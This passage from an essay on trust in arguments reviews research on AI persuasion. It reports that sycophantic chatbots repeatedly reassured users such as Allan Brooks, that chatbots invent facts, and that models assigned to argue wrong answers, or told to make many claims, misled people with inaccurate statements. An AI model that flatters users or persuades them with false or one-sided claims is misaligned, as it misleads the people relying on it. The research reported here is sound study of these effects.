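These figures cover only about half of the participants, because the researchers excluded anyone who said they had noticed the trick (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second). As Discover points out, those people tended to do well on the logic problems, so some of the rest may have been paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers. Some participants may also have rejected the argument out of loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs. That could explain why they rejected so many good arguments,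 but not why they rejected even more bad ones.

Trouche and colleagues argue that disagreement makes people careful. They note that people who already agree with a conclusion accept most arguments for it and are worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for an answer before forming an opinion has no view that the answer could contradict. A sycophantic chatbot supplies arguments for what the user already believes, which are the arguments people examine least.

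Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's status to affect how much effort listeners put into understanding the speaker's reasons. But they expect listeners who put in the same effort to reach about the same verdict, whoever is speaking. In an experiment they report, people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations.

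The result is hard to reconcile fully with the effect of Gowers's and Littlewood's names on mathematicians. One explanation is that the arguments left readers with different amounts of doubt. Readers need other evidence, such as who wrote an argument, only when they can't tell for themselves whether it works.

In ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber distinguish testimony, which a listener has to accept on trust, from an argument, which a listener can examine. A chatbot's answer often contains both. In the jacket example, the user could check the dates by reading the argument but could not check the 30-day rule that way.

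Philosophers also disagree about how much vigilance contributes to honest communication. Michaelian's *The evolution of testimony* uses research on detecting deception to argue that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. Sperber replied in 2013 that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. If Sperber is right, the trust that works well among people may work less well with a source that listeners cannot hold to account.

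### The guru effect

Vigilance can fail when readers admire an author they do not understand. Obscure writing is normally considered a fault, but Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that readers of an intellectual guru often judge a text to be profound when they have failed to grasp it. If they trust the author to have something important to say, they can take the text's difficulty as a sign of depth. Ordinary checking doesn't help, because they cannot find a claim precise enough to be wrong.

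Sperber argues that admiration can then grow out of control as it spreads. Suppose one reader praises a difficult book, a second trusts it because of that praise, and a third is impressed that two people admire it. By the time a hundred people recommend the book, a newcomer may think they all judged it independently. But if most of them relied on earlier praise, their recommendations together are little better evidence than the first one. The repeated reassurances that Allan Brooks got from ChatGPT similarly added little to the first.

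In 1996, the journal *Social Text* published a deliberately nonsensical paper by the physicist Alan Sokal, a well-known example of obscure writing getting past experienced readers. One acceptance shows that this can happen, but not how often. Eriksson suggests that the guru effect might also explain his results with the meaningless equation. But his abstracts had no famous author, so if that explanation is right, readers must have given mathematics itself some of the authority they would give a guru.

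### What limited this trust, and what AI changes

A sophisticated argument used to take training and time to produce, so it was some evidence that its author knew the subject. Suppose one new theory in ten is sound, and that half of the sound theories and 5% of the unsound ones come with a polished technical paper. A polished paper then multiplies the odds that a theory is sound by ten (0.5 ÷ 0.05), which raises the probability from 10% to about 53%.

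If AI lets people write such papers for 90% of sound theories and 60% of unsound ones, polish multiplies the odds that a theory is sound by only 1.5, and the probability rises to about 14%. A reader who gives polish as much weight as before will be much too trusting, even if it was a useful guide in the past. Readers who notice the change may instead distrust every polished argument, including the good ones.

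Reputation also gave authors a reason to be careful. Colleagues may put less trust in the next paper by a mathematician who published a false proof or an economist whose spreadsheet was wrong. A company can lose customers if its chatbot is often wrong, but no author loses standing over a single wrong answer in a private conversation. The assumption that Gowers would mention any evidence against his claim is also unsafe to make about a sycophantic model. Reputation matters again when somebody publishes the answer under their own name, as it did for the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings.

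People often judge a speaker by asking what the speaker would gain from misleading them. Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty a bigger problem in human communication than incompetence, because other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are. Asking about motive is little help when a chatbot invents a fact, because the error may benefit nobody. It is still useful when a company has an interest in the answer, for example when the chatbot recommends the company's own product.

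Rivals look for errors because they gain from finding them. Avianca's lawyers exposed the fake cases that Mata's lawyers had cited, and researchers who doubt a published theory can try to refute it. A conversation with a chatbot has no such opponent unless the user brings one in. Brooks, for example, had no rival who wanted his theory to fail. Public debate still has rivals, but AI can give them far more to read, as the doubling of submissions to STOC illustrates.

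Before AI, developing a technical argument usually took long enough for rivals to respond and for authors to notice their own mistakes. Corrections could still be slow, and Reinhart and Rogoff's incorrect figure went uncorrected for three years. But a person working with a chatbot can now turn a vague idea into a long technical document in a day, before anyone else has seen the first step.

AI could make some kinds of replication much easier. With the spreadsheet and the original data, a program could redo Reinhart and Rogoff's calculation in minutes and show how each choice affected the result. Researchers would still have to share their files and decide which choices were reasonable. AI could also help check proofs that are written so a computer can verify them. In these subjects, AI makes arguments easier to check as well as easier to produce.

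An AI could suggest a hundred plausible treatments in an afternoon, each with a convincing account of how it should work, but trials on patients do not speed up in the same way. CAST needed 22 months from the first enrolment to the decision to stop encainide and flecainide. If hospitals can test ten treatments a year and the number of plausible proposals rises from 20 to 200, the share they can test would fall from half to one in twenty. AI may help them choose better candidates, but the other proposals would remain untested, and some would look as convincing as encainide and flecainide did in 1987.

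## The same argument from an AI and from a person

Researchers have two direct ways to test whether people accept arguments more readily from AI than from other people. They can show people the same argument and change only its stated source, or they can compare how persuasive AI and human persuaders are.

AI might influence people more than other people do for three reasons. People might trust an answer more because an AI gave it. AI might write more persuasive arguments, which would work just as well under a person's name. Or people might consult AI more often because it is always available. A notice that an AI wrote a text could counter the first but would do little about the other two.

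### Changing only the label

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. An AI had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the message came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of those told of an author, 92% believed what they were told.

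On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.0 point less among people who saw the AI label than among people who saw the human label, with a 95% range from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. If the AI label made the messages more persuasive at all, it probably added less than a tenth of their average effect. But both labels claimed expertise, so a label that said only "written by AI" might have a different effect.

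Conversations about conspiracy theories gave a similar result at first. Nieman Lab describes the original experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. One possible explanation was that believers saw an AI as more impartial than a person.

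In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases. The 955 participants held either a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Their confidence in these beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. But not everyone in the "expert" group believed they were talking to a person. In that group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

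In a newer experiment, an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory more when it was presented as a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 554 people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Those in the two main groups debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who were told that their partner was an AI, and by 12.9 points among people who were told that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The 95% range for the difference is 2.6 to 9.2 points.

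This comparison leaves out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those who would otherwise have counted in that group. The 182 who remained may have been easier to persuade. If the excluded people changed their minds as much as people with the AI label did, the average for the whole group would be

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) ÷ 269 ≈ 11.0 points

and the gap would shrink from about 6 points to 4. If they did not change their minds at all, it would be less than 2. Ballot and colleagues suggest that source may matter more for health than for other subjects, or that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

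Research on other kinds of advice is also mixed. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human, and in one of its two experiments they agreed with the AI less on difficult cases. But *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* found that people were slightly more confident in their judgements about sport when the information they received carried an AI label. Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that people grant AI special authority.

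None of the three larger experiments used arguments for a false claim, so they cannot show whether an AI label makes people miss errors. A researcher could test this by giving people sound and flawed arguments, each labeled as written by an AI or by a human. If the AI label makes people careless, they should accept more of the flawed arguments when those are labeled as AI than when they are labeled as human.

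### AI against paid human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested false answers as well as true ones, and included the human comparison that most studies lack. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without knowing which. The researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

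| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| Claude | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |

When they argued for wrong answers, Claude lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did, but the humans also lowered it a good deal. A person giving the same wrong answers as Shaw and Nave's chatbot would therefore probably have caused part of the fall in accuracy that they found, though the tasks are too different to say how much.

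Claude also helped more than a human adviser did when it was right. Across right and wrong advice, people averaged about 69% accuracy with Claude and 70% with a human, close to their accuracy when working alone. Whether a more persuasive adviser helps or harms therefore depends on how often it is right.

The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, people followed DeepSeek v3 about as often overall as they had followed the human persuaders in the first experiment, though DeepSeek was better than those persuaders at arguing for wrong answers.

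These human persuaders were ordinary online workers who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues beforehand. They also recruited professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament. All the experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people being persuaded rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation, and did not learn whether their partner was human.

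| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

AI also persuaded people to give away money. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed something unrelated. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 7 pence.

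The experiments show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people even when nobody has identified it as an AI. A larger shift in policy opinions or donations does not show that anyone relied on AI too much, because these have no correct answer.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, it wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants found the limited AI more human-like than the unlimited one but less persuasive, so the AI's usual advantage did not come from passing as a person.

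The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The kinds of persuader, human or AI, that made more claims changed more minds. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment does not prove that the claims themselves made the difference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study, reports similar results. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

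More claims also meant less accurate ones. With the instruction to use facts and evidence, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages over all combinations were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The number of inaccurate claims in a conversation therefore rose from

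5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

to

22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy does not have to fall this far. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, some newer models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

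Participants in those experiments were poor at judging how accurate their partner was. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Checking was also impractical, because 37 claims at one minute each would take more than half an hour and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

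Hearing many relevant facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. But a persuader chooses facts that favour one side, much as the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number game could choose sets that fitted the player's guess. Someone who hears even 37 true claims in favour of a policy learns little from them about the case against it.

### Reliance before and after visible errors

Before chatbots, research on how people respond to advice from algorithms had mixed results. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes (algorithm aversion), and in 2019 Logg and colleagues reported that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's (algorithm appreciation). *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* summarises this research and adds that people without expertise in a subject were especially willing to rely on algorithms, and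 that people were less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they had even slight control over it. Much of this work used advice in fixed formats, such as a number or a choice between two options, with no argument to read.

Recent experiments with language models fit both patterns, depending on whether people have seen the AI make mistakes. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, described in both cases only as "an advisor". When the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, the AI persuaded them 83% of the time and the human 50%. Participants had no record of either advisor's performance at that point, so they did not need to see the AI succeed before relying on it.

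Participants then learned the correct answer after each question, which changed how much they relied on the AI.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded by the AI on the fifth | Persuaded by the human on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 90% | 51% |
| Half right | 55% | 45% |

A poor record reduced the AI's persuasiveness far more than the human advisers', but the AI had started so far ahead that it was still no less persuasive than they were. The human advisers were better at persuading people of true claims (65%) than false ones (33%). The gap was smaller for the AI (78% and 63%), but the experiment was too small to establish that people were worse at telling true claims from false ones with the AI.

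In the same experiment, almost everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, so special trust in AI could have helped it succeed. But about half of the people with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no measurable difference to how often the human advisers succeeded (51% in one group and 47% in the other). This suggests that the AI's longer and more fluent arguments mattered more than its identity, although the groups were small and the beliefs were not randomly assigned.

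Liu and colleagues' quiz takers also became more cautious. At first, they followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice. The gap shrank by about one point with each question, to about 4 points by the tenth. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and people remained confident in the right one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

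People were right to trust Claude less, and should probably have become warier of the human persuaders too, because both argued for wrong answers about half the time. This caution differs somewhat from the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues described, in which people gave up an algorithm that was still better than the alternative. The adjustment depends on people finding out that the AI was wrong, since Jones and colleagues' participants did not learn which advisers to rely on when they received no feedback.

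### How often people ask

A chatbot can have more influence than a friend simply because people ask it more questions. Suppose that someone asks friends 5 factual questions a month and a chatbot 50, and that each source is wrong 10% of the time. In the quiz experiment, people followed human persuaders to the wrong answer about 35% of the time and Claude about 46%. At those rates, the number of wrong answers the person accepts each month is

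friends: 5 × 0.10 × 0.35 ≈ 0.2

chatbot: 50 × 0.10 × 0.46 = 2.3

If the person followed the chatbot only as readily as they followed a friend, the second figure would still be about 1.8. Most of the difference therefore comes from the number of questions. The person would also receive 45 correct answers from the chatbot, so more errors in total would not necessarily leave them worse informed.

The frequency of conversations matters even more because the effect of a single one fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

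Experiments with labels and contests between persuaders can't measure this kind of influence, because the researchers decide how many conversations each person has. A better test would give a random half of a group access to a chatbot for several months and let everyone choose what to ask and whom to ask. The researchers would record which questions people took to the chatbot, where the other half took theirs, and how accurate both groups' beliefs were at the end. They would also need to know what people would have done without the chatbot, since accepting its answer unchecked may be better than guessing but worse than asking a pharmacist.
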